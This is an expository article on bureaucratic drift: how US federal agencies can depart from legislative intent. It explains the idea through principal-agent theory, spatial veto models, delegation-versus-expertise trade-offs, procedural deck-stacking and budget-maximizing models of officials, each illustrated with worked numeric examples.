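# Bureaucratic drift: how agencies depart from what legislatures intended

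## What bureaucratic drift is and how it can happen

Bureaucratic drift is the gap between the policy a legislature intended when it passed a law and the policy a government agency makes because of its own preferences. The term comes from American political science. Most of the theory concerns the United States, where Congress writes laws in fairly general terms and federal agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration fill in the details. The people who run these agencies are not elected. They generally know more about their subject than legislators do, and they often have their own views on what the policy should be. If they act on those views, voters may get a policy that their representatives never voted for.

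Scholars disagree about how common drift is and how well legislatures can prevent it. Some have described agencies as a branch of government that answers to nobody, while others argue that agencies mostly do what Congress wants, even when Congress seems to pay no attention. Both sides start from the same account of how a law becomes policy and who can stop an agency that departs from what Congress intended.

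### From statute to policy

A bill becomes federal law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass it and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. The statute usually states a goal, names an agency to pursue it and sets some conditions. It seldom settles every detail, such as how much of a pollutant a factory may release. The agency's discretion is the range of choices the statute leaves open.

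Agencies use much of that discretion to write rules, which bind the public much as statutes do. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual procedure. *The Political Economy of Law*, by McNollgast (2007, the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast), describes its steps. The agency must give notice that it will consider an issue, without favouring any outcome in advance. It must invite comments from all interested parties and let them take part in the proceeding, though how much they can take part often depends on the particular statute. It must then address the evidence they submit and show a reasoned link between that evidence and its decision. If the agency skips a step, opponents can challenge the rule in court.

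Courts can also reject a rule as "arbitrary and capricious". The White House reviews major proposals through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the president's budget office. The unit has no formal veto, but it can delay a rule indefinitely. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, treat it and the courts as the same kind of overseer, one that can block a rule but ordinarily cannot write a different one.

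Some agency policy never goes through this process. The 1946 Act exempts general statements of policy and rules that merely interpret the law, and courts have struggled to determine which rules qualify (Gersen 2011, *Designing Agencies*). In enforcing policy, officials also decide whom to inspect, which violations to pursue, how to rule on individual cases and where to spend money. These decisions can make a policy stricter or looser in practice than it is on paper.

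An agency can therefore change its policy substantially while its statute stays the same. For many years the Food and Drug Administration said it had no authority to regulate tobacco, and then it said that it did. An agency can also shift policy by declining to act. In a case that the Supreme Court decided in 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency argued that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases. Gersen cites both agencies as evidence against the common belief that officials always want more authority.

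Legislators delegate so much partly because Congress has neither the time nor the specialists to set thousands of technical standards. They may also be unsure what a policy will do, and an agency can adjust it as it learns. Sometimes they delegate because the subject is controversial. A detailed statute is sure to anger somebody, whereas a vague one lets members of Congress claim credit for the goal and blame the agency for the burdens. Callander and Krehbiel focus on how slowly Congress changes laws. Revising a law often takes more than a bare majority, so laws stay fixed while the world changes, and an agency with discretion can adapt the policy when Congress cannot.

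### The principal and the agent

Political scientists took their way of describing the resulting problem from economics. A principal is someone who needs a task done, and an agent is the person to whom the principal delegates it. Here the principal is usually the legislature and the agent is the agency. McNollgast separate two kinds of disadvantage for the principal. "Agency costs" are the expense of employing and supervising the agent. "Agency losses" are what the principal loses when the agent makes choices that the principal would not have made. (The word "agency" in both phrases means the relationship, not a government office.)

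In their account, losses arise when three conditions hold together. First, the agent can act without getting the principal's informed consent, so the principal can respond only afterward. Second, the agent and the principal want different things. Third, the principal cannot reverse the agent's action without giving something up.

All three are common in government. An agency issues its rule first, and Congress reacts afterward, if at all. Officials may care more than the enacting majority did about clean air, or about the health of the industry they regulate. Reversing an agency is hard, and writers on the subject have usually said this is because Congress would need its own experts to judge what the agency's experts have done. McNollgast think that explanation is incomplete. Congress has its own staff and expert offices, and interest groups are eager to inform it, so agencies have no monopoly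 on information. But collecting and judging the information takes effort, and some departures from the law will not be worth the effort of finding them. McNollgast also point out that correcting an agency by law requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and normally the president, who may disagree with one another. The spatial model further on isolates this obstacle, which has nothing to do with information.

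### Slack, capture and policy drift

Several other things can go wrong with a law after it passes, and writers do not always keep them apart from drift.

Slack is low effort or waste. A slack agency may share the legislature's aims entirely and still produce poor rules because its staff prefer leisure or comfortable budgets to hard work, whereas a drifting agency may work very hard at something the legislature did not ask for. Some scholars use "drift" for both, and Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson cite as an example the 1987 article that gave the subject much of its present shape. They separate the two because the remedies differ. In their model, an agency decides whether to regulate and how much effort to put in, and an overseer who can see only part of that effort approves or rejects the rule. Where slack is the main problem, the public can gain from an overseer who is more hostile to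 regulation than the public is, because the agency has to do better work to get its rule through. The arrangement fails only if the agency gives up on regulating altogether. Where drift is the main problem, they find that such oversight helps only when it deters the agency from regulating. The public would then do at least as well under one of two blunter arrangements, no oversight or no regulation.

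An agency is captured when it comes to serve the industry or interest group it is supposed to regulate. Capture can cause drift, because the agency may take on preferences that the legislature did not share. But a legislature may also want the industry to have its way. The early Consumer Product Safety Commission had to contract out the writing of its rules, usually for less than the work cost, so only groups with a strong interest in the outcome volunteered. McNollgast describe this as a case of procedures producing a "captured" agency. If Congress intended that result, the agency was captured but did not drift.

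Policy drift is different from bureaucratic drift. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define it as a change in a policy's effects that happens because nobody updates the rules as circumstances change. For example, a minimum wage that does not rise with inflation buys less every year. People who gain from this erosion have reason to block updates, and blocking is easier than legislating and attracts less notice. Policy drift may occur even when the agency faithfully carries out the law. From outside, it can be hard to distinguish from bureaucratic drift. If the number of inspectors does not keep up with the population, enforcement weakens, and an agency that Congress has left short of staff looks much like one that is neglecting its work. Galvin and Hacker use "conversion" for cases in which officials change a policy's effects themselves, often by reinterpreting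 ambiguous rules. Conversion is closer to bureaucratic drift, though they acknowledge that it frequently overlaps with policy drift.

Finally, a later Congress or president with different aims can steer the agency away from the original bargain. This is coalitional drift, which Gersen calls legislative drift.

### Where the idea came from

People worried about officials making law long before any of these terms existed. McCubbins, writing in the magazine *Regulation*, traces the worry to the followers of Thomas Jefferson, who wanted Congress to write specific statutes because they believed an administrator with wide latitude would in effect be legislating. Their belief became known as the nondelegation doctrine. Delegation grew anyway, and it grew faster from the late 1880s as the federal government began to regulate the railroads and then the trusts.

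The Progressives of the early twentieth century and the New Dealers after them welcomed the change. They distrusted legislatures as slow, amateur and open to special interests, and wanted broad mandates for expert civil servants hired on merit. James Landis, a leading defender of this view, argued in 1938 that the administrative process made up for what courts and legislatures could not do. Criticism grew after the 1960s. The political scientist Theodore Lowi attacked broad delegation in *The End of Liberalism*, and by the late 1970s, as Gersen recounts, the view that delegation was abdication dominated academic debate. Economists of the public choice school, who analyse politics as the pursuit of private interest, added that officials would use their freedom to enlarge their budgets or favour special interests.

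Admirers and critics of the agencies disagreed about whether their independence was a good thing, but many on both sides assumed it was real. In the early 1980s a group of scholars began to question that assumption, and Weingast in particular applied the economics of principals and agents to Congress and its agencies. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) then asked whether and how elected officials can make sure that agencies carry out their policy intentions. They treated two kinds of control within one framework: oversight, which means watching an agency and rewarding or punishing it, and administrative procedures, which are the steps an agency must follow before it decides. Lawyers had mostly explained these procedures as protections for citizens, but McCubbins, Noll and Weingast also treated them as a way for politicians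 to keep control of policy.

Twenty years later, the same three authors wrote the McNollgast survey, in which they side with scholars who think that elected officials can and do control agencies. But their earlier spatial model shows how an agency can drift without being corrected, even when Congress can see what it is doing.

### A model on a line

A spatial model represents policies as positions on a line. Each actor has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and prefers policies closer to that point. The numbers below are invented, but the reasoning follows McNollgast.

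In a hypothetical example, limits on factory smoke range from 0 (no limit) to 100 (the strictest anyone has proposed). The House's ideal point is 30, the Senate's is 50 and the president's is 60. Policy starts at 10. All three prefer 40 to 10, so they agree on 40 and write it into the statute. They give the job of enforcing it to an agency whose ideal point is 75. Congress is too divided to override a veto, so any further law needs the consent of all three.

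The agency would like to set policy at 75, but that is too strict for the president, the House and the Senate, who could override it with a new law. The president prefers 60 and would sign any bill that sets policy above 45, because 45 and 75 are both 15 points from 60. The House would push for a bill close to 45 and the Senate for one at 50, so the agency would end up with a policy somewhere between the two.

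Now suppose the agency chooses 60. This is the president's ideal policy, so the president will veto any bill to change it. The House is now 30 points from its ideal, up from 10 under the statute, and can do nothing about it. The policy therefore stays at 60, which is 20 points from the law. The agency is 15 points short of what it wanted, but it could not have done better by choosing a higher number.

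Every position from 30 to 60 is safe in the same way. The president would veto a bill to lower the limit because it would move policy further from the president's ideal point, and the House would not pass a bill to raise it because that would move policy further from the House's. Positions outside the range are not safe, because all three would gain from a slightly lower limit at 65 and from a slightly higher one at 25. The Senate does not affect the range because its ideal point lies between the other two.

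An agency therefore needs only one protector. An agency that wanted a very lax limit of 10 could bring policy down to 30 and rely on the House, just as the agency that wants 75 relies on the president. An agency that wanted 55 could adopt 55. How far an agency can go depends on how much the elected actors disagree. If the president's ideal point were 50, the same as the Senate's, the safe range would end at 50, and the agency that wants 75 could move policy by only 10 points. If all three shared an ideal point of 40, there would be no room for drift.

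Everyone in this example is fully informed. The House knows what the agency has done and exactly how to correct it, but it lacks the votes of the others. Giving Congress better information would therefore leave the policy at 60, even though that is the obvious remedy when an agency knows more than Congress does.

### What a veto changes

Now suppose the statute lets either chamber strike down the agency's policy by its own vote, without the president, and that doing so returns the limit to 40. An actor with this power wants to use it if 40 is closer to its ideal point than the agency's policy is.

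| Actor | Ideal point | Distance from 40, the law | Distance from 60, the agency's choice | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 30 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Senate | 50 | 10 | 10 | neither |
| President | 60 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Agency | 75 | 35 | 15 | 60 |

The House strikes down 60, and it would do the same to 50 or 41, because it prefers the law's 40 to any higher policy. The Senate would strike down any policy below 40, because it prefers 40 to anything lower. Only 40 is acceptable to both chambers, so the drift is gone. Once restored, 40 stays in force because it lies inside the range that no new law can disturb. This result depends on each chamber holding the power separately. If the House alone held it, an agency with lax views could still bring policy down to 30, the House's ideal.

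If the disapproval also requires the president's signature, the president, who prefers 60 to 40, refuses to sign, and the agency keeps its 20 points. This kind of disapproval gives Congress no new power, because it needs the consent of the same three actors who could already have passed a new law. It is weaker than a new law in one respect, since it can only restore 40. If the agency had moved the limit to 75, the president would still have refused to return to 40, because 40 is 20 points from the president's ideal and 75 is only 15. The president would have signed an ordinary bill setting the limit at 50, which is 10 points from that ideal.

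When the elected actors cannot agree, the agency's policy stays in place under ordinary lawmaking, but policy reverts to the statute if either chamber has a veto. American law has moved from the one-chamber veto toward ordinary lawmaking. Congress wrote many one-chamber vetoes into its statutes before the Supreme Court ended them in 1983. Herz points out in *The Legislative Veto in Times of Political Reversal* that the general review law Congress passed in 1996 relies instead on a joint resolution of disapproval.

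### The model's assumptions

The model treats policy as having one dimension, but real bills can trade one issue for another. A president who likes a strict smoke limit might accept a looser one in return for money for a favoured programme. Such bargains would make some positions between 30 and 60 less safe than they are in the model. Congress can also forbid the agency to spend money on enforcing a particular rule, and it can put officials through gruelling hearings without passing a new law. An agency that expects such treatment may hold back even where it could safely move policy in the model.

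The model also overstates Congress's power by letting it correct an agency instantly and without effort. Actual agencies make far more decisions than Congress could ever take up, so many departures that all three elected actors dislike will survive because no single one justifies a bill. However, the model overstates the agency's freedom by ruling out veto overrides. In McNollgast's own version, which allows them, the agency may have to stop short of the president's ideal point, at the position where two thirds of each chamber would no longer vote for a correction.

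Everyone's preferences are also common knowledge in the model. Suppose the president's ideal point was 60, but the agency thought it was 68 and set the limit there. The president would sign anything above 52, and the agency would finish near 52 when it could have had 60. An agency unsure of its protector's preferences has reason to stay well inside the safe range. The consequences of each policy are known as well, which removes one of the main reasons for delegating. If the agency learned something after the law passed that made 45 better for everyone than 40 had seemed, Congress might be glad of the departure. A veto that held the agency at exactly 40 would prevent it from using that knowledge unless the chambers had learned it too.

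The definition of drift depends most on the assumption that the legislature has a single intent, here the number 40, although whether a body of several hundred members can have one intent is disputed. The model gives each chamber one ideal point, that of its median member, who has as many colleagues wanting a stricter policy as a looser one. Even with that simplification, 40 was a compromise between the House, the Senate and the president, and it was nobody's first choice. When the agency departs from the law by moving policy to 60, the result is 20 points further from the House's ideal, exactly as far from the Senate's as before, and 20 points closer to the president's.

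## How legislatures decide how much discretion to give and what procedures to attach

In the smoke-limit model, the law was fixed and the question was how far an agency could stray from it. But Congress also decides how much discretion to give the agency, and it gives a great deal. In *Democratic Rulemaking*, de Figueiredo and Stiglitz (2015) count more than 2,800 final rules from federal agencies in 2013, compared with 72 public laws from Congress. The amount of discretion varies widely by subject.

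Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare the choice to a firm's decision whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can work out the details of a policy in its own committees, which takes time and tends to fill the law with favours for members' districts, or it can leave the details to an agency, which knows more but may want something else. In their theory, legislators want above all to be re-elected, and they shift work to the agency until shifting more would do them more political harm than good.

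Congress writes nearly all of tax law itself. Members benefit politically from granting tax breaks to particular industries, and they would lose that benefit if an agency filled in the details. At the other extreme is airline safety, where Congress leaves much of the detail to an agency. Politicians get little credit when planes land safely, but the public expects an explanation when one crashes. Congress and the president also want much the same thing, and failures are easy to see.

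Many laws give officials limited discretion. A farm law, for example, might let them set price supports from 60 to 90 percent of a benchmark price. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012) describes every statute as a set of permitted policies and measures discretion by the size of the set, so a statute that permits only one policy leaves no discretion.

### The trade between expertise and control

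An example with invented numbers shows what a legislature gains and loses by widening the set of policies an agency may choose. The right policy is the one the legislature would choose if it knew everything the agency knows. It is a number between −30 and 30, and every value is equally likely. Only the agency knows the number, and it always wants a policy 10 higher. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the actual policy and the right one, so a miss of 10 is a loss of 100 and a miss of 20 is a loss of 400.

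If the legislature writes a fixed rule, its best choice is 0, the middle of the range. That rule is sometimes exactly right and sometimes off by 30, for a loss of 900, and its average loss is 300. If the legislature gives the agency full discretion, the agency always sets policy 10 too high, for a loss of 100. In this example, the legislature therefore does better on average by delegating to the expert agency, even though the agency is biased.

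The legislature can do better still by forbidding any policy above 20. When the right policy is 10 or less, the cap makes no difference and the loss is 100 as before. When the right policy is above 10, the cap keeps the agency from going as high as it would like. If the right policy is 25, for example, the agency would choose 35 without the cap and miss by 10. With the cap it chooses 20 and misses by 5. The right policy is above 10 a third of the time, and the loss then averages about 33. The overall average is two thirds of 100 plus one third of 33, or about 78.

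The best cap is 20. The cap constrains the agency when the right policy is between 10 and 30, and 20 is the middle of that range, so it is right on average in those cases. A lower cap would constrain the agency more often, but it would also keep policy too low when a high number was needed. The legislature needs no floor because this agency never wants to go too low.

If the agency instead wants 20 more than the right policy, full discretion produces a loss of 400, which is worse than the fixed rule. The best cap falls to 10, with an average loss of about 222.

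| Extra amount the agency wants | Cost of a fixed rule | Cost of full discretion | Best cap | Cost with best cap | Policies the agency chooses under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | none needed | 0 | −30 to 30 |
| 10 | 300 | 100 | 20 | 78 | −20 to 20 |
| 20 | 300 | 400 | 10 | 222 | −10 to 10 |
| 30 | 300 | 900 | 0 | 300 | 0 only |

The last column illustrates the ally principle, the prediction that a principal gives more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to its own. As the gap grows, the range of choices shrinks, and at a gap of 30 the best cap amounts to a fixed rule. In general, if the right policy lies between −R and R and the agency wants g more, the best cap is R − g and the average loss is g²(1 − 2g/3R), as long as g is no larger than R. If g is larger, the legislature should write a fixed rule, which has an average loss of R²/3.

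Legislators should, however, delegate more when they are less certain of the right policy, even to an agency they do not entirely trust. If the gap stays at 20 but the right policy can lie anywhere from −60 to 60, the loss from the fixed rule rises to 1,200, because the legislature's guess is much worse, while the loss from full discretion stays at 400. The best cap rises to 40, and the agency chooses among policies from −40 to 40. If the legislature knew the right policy lay between −20 and 20, it would give the same agency no discretion.

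Kathleen Bawn made a related argument about procedures in 1995. According to Wikisum's *Political control versus expertise*, a set of student notes on her article, legislators can reduce their uncertainty about what the agency will do or about whether the resulting regulation is the best one, but reducing one tends to increase the other.

The example assumes that the agency already knows the right policy. Often it has to find out, and a cap reduces its gain from doing so. Under full discretion, the agency that wants 20 too much gains 300 from learning the right number, measured by squared distance from its own target, because it can then hit that target. Under the cap of 10 it gains only about 44, because two thirds of the time it would set policy at the cap with or without the research. If the agency counts doing the research as a loss of 100, it will skip it and set policy at 10. The legislature's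 loss is then 400, which is more than it would have been under a fixed rule.

Gersen describes several newer models in which agencies must invest in expertise. In one, by Bendor and Meirowitz, politicians may prefer to delegate to an agency that disagrees with them, because it is more likely to make that investment. The ally principle therefore holds most reliably when the agency already has expertise.

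### Counting discretion in major American laws

Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory on 257 major federal laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They began with the political scientist David Mayhew's list of important postwar legislation, added the laws of 1991 and 1992, and dropped treaties, constitutional amendments and laws without an adequate summary in the *Congressional Quarterly*. From the summaries they counted each law's major provisions and worked out what share of them gave discretion to the executive branch. They also checked each law for fourteen kinds of constraint, such as time limits, spending limits, required reports, public hearings, rights of appeal and legislative vetoes. Their index is

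discretion = share of provisions that delegate × (1 − kinds of constraint present ÷ 14).

If half of a law's provisions delegate and the law contains seven of the fourteen constraints, it scores 0.25.

The average discretion score was 0.18. A typical law delegated in 28 percent of its provisions and contained just over four kinds of constraint. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, and most of those concerned taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. None of the eighty major provisions in the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 delegated. Only nine laws scored above 0.5, and laws on defence, health and the environment were prominent among the high scorers. The share of provisions that delegated stayed roughly level over the period, but discretion fell because Congress attached more constraints to them.

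Epstein and O'Halloran treat the low average as evidence against the view that Congress has abdicated. That evidence is weaker than it looks because the index counts every provision equally. One sentence telling an agency to set safe limits for air pollution may transfer more power than fifty minor provisions. The index also counts every constraint equally, so a required report lowers the score as much as a legislative veto does. Very short laws tend to get extreme scores. The act that made Martin Luther King's birthday a holiday scored zero because its only major provision did not delegate. The index is better suited to comparing laws than to measuring how much power agencies have.

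The ally principle has to be tested by comparing laws, and the results of these comparisons fit it. Under divided government, when one party does not control the presidency and both chambers, laws scored about 0.04 lower on discretion, other things equal, which is roughly a fifth of the average. Discretion was higher on complex subjects, which Epstein and O'Halloran identified by the number of hearings a committee held. An additional 24 hearings, or one standard deviation, added about 0.02 to the score. Discretion was also higher when the committee handling the bill was out of step with its party, as the agriculture committee was. Members who distrust a committee have more reason to let an agency decide.

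These are correlations, and the one between divided government and lower discretion is open to doubt because the regressions do not control for the year a law passed. Discretion was high in the 1960s, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, and low in the 1980s, when government was divided, so something else that changed between those decades could explain part of the difference. Party control clearly does not explain all the variation, since discretion was unusually high in Nixon's first term, under divided government, and unusually low under Carter, whose party controlled Congress.

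Congress can also respond to a hostile president by delegating power to officials whom the president cannot easily remove. Postell (2019), in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, reviews research showing that Congress tends to do this under divided government. A count of delegating provisions would not show this pattern, because it treats a grant to an independent commission the same as a grant to a cabinet secretary.

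### Longer laws and other legislatures

In their 2002 book *Deliberate Discretion?*, John Huber and Charles Shipan used a simpler measure of discretion, the length of the law. They reasoned that among laws on the same subject, a longer one usually contains more instructions and leaves officials less room. They compared laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, across American states, and labour laws across parliamentary democracies.

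Medicaid laws tended to be longer in states where the legislature and governor were in conflict, but mainly when legislators had the resources to write them. This adds a condition to the ally principle. A part-time legislature with few staff may distrust an agency and still have to delegate, because it cannot write the detailed law it would prefer. In parliamentary systems, the conflict is often within the cabinet, where a minister from one party may depart from what the coalition partners agreed. Huber and Shipan found that governments facing such conflict tended to write longer laws.

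Legislators write less detailed statutes when they expect to be able to correct the agency later. Gersen reports that, among the states Huber and Shipan studied, those whose legislatures could veto agency rules wrote less detailed statutes. Gersen also cites a 1997 study by Bawn, which found that members of Congress who sat on an agency's oversight committee were less likely to seek limits on its discretion in advance. Unlike other members, they could expect to influence the agency afterward.

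Researchers have since used software to analyze far more laws than people could code by hand. In *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning* (2020), Anastasopoulos and Bertelli trained a program on provisions of European Union law that people had already coded, then applied it to EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017. In *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (2021), Vannoni, Ash and Morelli used software to parse the grammar of American state laws and identify who must or may do what. They found that legislatures delegated more to governors under unified government, as the ally principle predicts, and wrote more detailed laws after reforms that made agencies more independent. The problem of judging a provision's importance remains, because a minor clause and a sweeping one can have the same grammar.

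### When the bureaucracy is weak

Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance* drops the earlier models' assumption that an agency can carry out whatever it decides. In their model, an official aims at a policy and misses by a random amount because subordinates are corrupt, disobedient or absent. The largest possible miss is Ω, and small misses are more likely than large ones. With quadratic losses, the misses alone cause everyone an average loss of Ω²/6, so doubling the largest possible miss from 6 to 12 raises that loss from 6 to 24.

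Low capacity also weakens the law's influence on officials. Politicians in the model see results but not intentions, so they can punish an official only when the result falls outside the permitted range. Aiming a little closer to that range makes a capable official much less likely to be punished, but it barely changes the risk for an official whose results vary widely, who therefore has less reason to do it. When the expected penalty is small, the furthest any statute can move officials from their preferred policy is inversely proportional to Ω, the worst error, so doubling Ω halves that distance.

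Huber and McCarty argue that a legislature with a weak bureaucracy must allow officials more autonomy than it would like, and that it passes fewer laws because new ones achieve less. They offer no data but suggest comparing American states, or the federal government before and after the civil service reform of 1883. If they are right, broad discretion is not always a sign of trust. Legislators may write a vague law because officials could not have followed a precise one.

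### Procedure as control

A cap limits what the agency can do with its knowledge. Legislators would lose less if they could change what the agency wants. In the worked example, when the agency wants 20 too much, the legislature loses 222 even under the best cap. Narrowing that gap to 10 would reduce the loss to 78. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that the procedures an agency must follow can have this kind of effect.

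In the smoke-limit model, the coalition behind a law can seldom restore the original policy once the agency has moved it, so legislators have to control the agency in advance. If they know what outcome they want, they can write it into the statute. If what they want depends on facts that nobody has yet, they can still decide who takes part in the agency's decisions and who has to prove what.

One purpose of procedure is to warn politicians of what an agency plans to do. Notice and comment requires the agency to announce its plans while the old policy is still in force, before the new one can gain supporters who would protect it. Formal rulemaking, a stricter procedure, adds a trial-like hearing with witnesses and cross-examination, and a written record that must contain substantial evidence for the decision. These steps give politicians time to intervene, for instance by cutting off money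 for the proceeding. The agency cannot easily use that time to build support for a decision it has already made, because a court may overturn the decision if there is proof that the agency prejudged it.

Procedures also favour some groups over others, for example by deciding who carries the burden of proof. A manufacturer must prove that a drug is safe before selling it, so a drug of uncertain safety stays off the market. For chemicals, according to McCubbins and colleagues, the agency must prove that the product is dangerous, so a chemical of uncertain safety stays on sale. Requiring manufacturers to prove safety helps environmentalists, and requiring the agency to prove danger helps chemical companies, before any official has looked at the evidence.

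Money also matters. An agency that can pay for its own research, and can help poorly organised groups take part, depends less on what the industry chooses to tell it. Standing, the right to bring a case in court, matters too. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to prepare environmental impact statements, and de Figueiredo and Stiglitz point out that this requirement gives environmental groups grounds to challenge a decision. An agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to consider these groups' views from the start.

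McCubbins and colleagues say that such rules "stack the deck" for the groups that the enacting coalition wanted to help. The coalition only has to make sure that the interests behind the original bargain keep their influence when the agency decides, so it does not have to foresee each decision. They add that the agency then runs on a kind of autopilot, in which policy changes when the favoured groups change their minds, without a new law from Congress.

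McCubbins and colleagues use air pollution as their main case. In 1970 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to write its rules informally, with few required steps. Courts then ordered the agency to keep areas with clean air from becoming significantly dirtier. McCubbins and colleagues argue that the coalition behind the 1970 law had not expected this and could no longer undo it. In 1977 Congress made the agency keep a fuller written record and state the reasons for its rules more clearly. They interpret this change as protection against further surprises.

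### Why Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act

Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946 without a recorded vote. Legal scholars have usually explained it as consolidating protections that courts had developed in the 1930s. McNollgast (1999), in *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, ask why the law took so long to enact. Conservatives had pushed a similar measure, the Walter–Logan bill, through Congress in 1940. President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed that bill, but the New Deal Democrats accepted a procedural law six years later.

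They argue that the Democrats' prospects had changed. While Roosevelt was president, supporters of the New Deal could rely on the agencies, and procedures would only have slowed them down. After he died in 1945, New Deal supporters expected a Republican president who might turn the same agencies against New Deal policies. Democrats had also feared the courts in the 1930s, but the judges were friendlier after thirteen years of Democratic presidents. Procedures that judges would enforce now looked like a way to make existing policy harder for later coalitions to change.

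The timing is good evidence for this account, since a general wish for fairness does not explain why the same party resisted in 1940 and agreed in 1946. McNollgast also find that members' positions on economic regulation explain much of the voting on the Walter–Logan bill. However, the 1946 Act was a compromise with different provisions, so the two episodes are only roughly comparable. The Act is also an imprecise way to stack the deck, because it covers agencies with very different clients and lets anyone comment on a proposed rule. It mainly favours the status quo, which in 1946 was the New Deal, because each step makes policy harder to change and opponents get another chance to block the change in court.

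### Does deck-stacking work?

Critics doubt that procedures control agencies as reliably as the theory requires. Gersen cites work by Hill and Brazier and by Arnold, who argue that procedures control agencies only if the coalition gives clear guidance, designs the procedures to last and can count on judges to enforce them. Judges have their own policy views. They came to demand much longer records from agencies through what lawyers call "hard look" review, and de Figueiredo and Stiglitz note that this may have hampered programmes Congress wanted.

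The warning system has gaps as well. Agencies often settle the content of a rule in private meetings before they publish the notice. Interest groups may mislead Congress about what an agency is doing. If deck-stacking succeeds, the favoured groups will have no reason to complain, even when they and the agency have together moved away from what Congress wanted.

Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested deck-stacking directly, on the fees that Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, pays to doctors. O'Sullivan (1998), in *Medicare*, explains that a 1989 law created a new fee schedule, in force from 1992, meant to tie each payment to the resources a service uses. The Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran the programme, published its proposed rule on 5 July 1991, took comments, and issued the final rule on 25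 November. If notice and comment favours the groups a law is meant to help, the agency should have responded most to the doctors who stood to gain from the new system. Balla found that it responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall.

Balla does not conclude that Congress had little influence, which leaves supporters of the theory room to reply. Notice is also supposed to warn politicians, and here they learned of the rule in time to act. The Senate Committee on Finance's *Medicare Physician Payment Reform Regulations* (1991) records a hearing that one of its subcommittees held on 19 July, two weeks after the proposal and four months before the final rule. Doctors facing cuts may have complained to senators, and the agency may have given way to the senators. The dates are consistent with this, but they do not show that the hearing changed any fee.

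The reply also makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can now explain an agency siding with the intended beneficiaries (the procedures stacked the deck) or with their opponents (the procedures alerted Congress). Huber and Shipan complained in their 2002 book that the theory was too general to refute easily, and more than a decade later de Figueiredo and Stiglitz found little direct evidence for or against it. Balla's result is evidence against only one procedure in one programme. That procedure, notice and comment, is open to everyone, so it was not the most likely one to favour a particular group. A fairer test would compare agencies' decisions before and after Congress changed a burden of proof or a rule of standing, since these treat groups unequally by design.

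## What officials want: bigger budgets, better work or the mission

In the worked example of discretion, the agency simply wanted a policy 10 or 20 higher than the right one. Other writers have tried to explain such gaps by what officials want from their jobs, but they disagree about whether that is mainly larger budgets, more interesting work or a policy they believe in. The answer matters for control because a threat to cut an agency's budget deters only officials who would mind losing the money.

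The American economist Anthony Downs described five types of officials in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Climbers want power, income and prestige, while conservers want to keep the security and convenience they already have. The other three types combine self-interest with a wider loyalty. Zealots are loyal to a particular policy, advocates to their agency or a broad field of policy, and statesmen to society as a whole. Most later theories concentrate on one motive at a time.

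### Bigger budgets

The economist William Niskanen set out the best-known theory in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of an agency tries to get the largest possible budget, because pay, perks and importance grow with it. In his theory, only the agency knows what its services cost, and the legislature can only accept or refuse its offer of a set amount of output for a set budget.

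Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, restate the theory in equations, which are easier to follow with example numbers. Suppose the legislature values Q units of a service at 100Q − Q², so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and every unit costs 60. The legislature's gain is value minus cost, or 40Q − Q², which is largest at 20 units. Those units are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, for a gain of 400.

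The agency looks instead for the largest output that the legislature would still pay for. At 40 units, the value and the cost are both 2,400. The agency offers 40 units for 2,400, and the legislature neither gains nor loses by accepting. (In practice, the agency would offer slightly fewer than 40 to make sure the legislature accepts.) The agency must also keep the legislature from asking for less. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that it does this by exaggerating the cost of any smaller output. If it claims that 20 units would cost 1,600, the legislature sees no advantage in ordering 20.

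This agency produces every unit at the lowest possible cost, so it has no slack, but it produces twice as many units as the legislature would want if it knew the true cost. Slack appears when the service is cheaper. If each unit cost 40, the agency would produce 50 units, because the legislature's valuation peaks there at 2,500. The work would cost only 2,000, and the agency could spend the other 500 on extras such as unnecessary staff.

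Niskanen argued that legislators hand over their whole gain because the members who value a service most tend to sit on the committee that oversees it. The committee wants a large programme as much as the agency does, and it gives the full legislature a budget to approve or reject. His remedies were to make agencies compete and to buy more services from private firms.

### How a legislature can resist

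Miller and Moe object that Niskanen's legislature reveals the most it would pay and then lets the agency choose. A committee could do better by announcing that it will pay the same price for every unit and asking how much the agency can supply at each price. If the agency doesn't know how much the committee values the service, it can't tell whether inflating the price would raise its budget or lose it the order. It therefore does best to answer truthfully, and the committee orders 20 units.

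In this example, a flat price protects the committee even if the agency knows how much the committee values the service, because the agency has no reason to lie about its cost. At a price of 60, the committee buys 20 units and the agency receives 1,200. If the agency claims to need 70, the committee buys only 15 units and the budget falls to 1,050. A price of 50 would bring in 1,250, but the agency would have to produce 25 units at a cost of 1,500.

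Secrecy matters more when costs rise with output. The right-hand columns below assume a total cost of 60Q + Q².

| How the committee buys | Units, constant cost | Legislature's gain | Units, rising cost | Legislature's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts an all-or-nothing offer | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| It pays a flat price, and the agency knows its demand | 20 | 400 | about 13 | about 178 |
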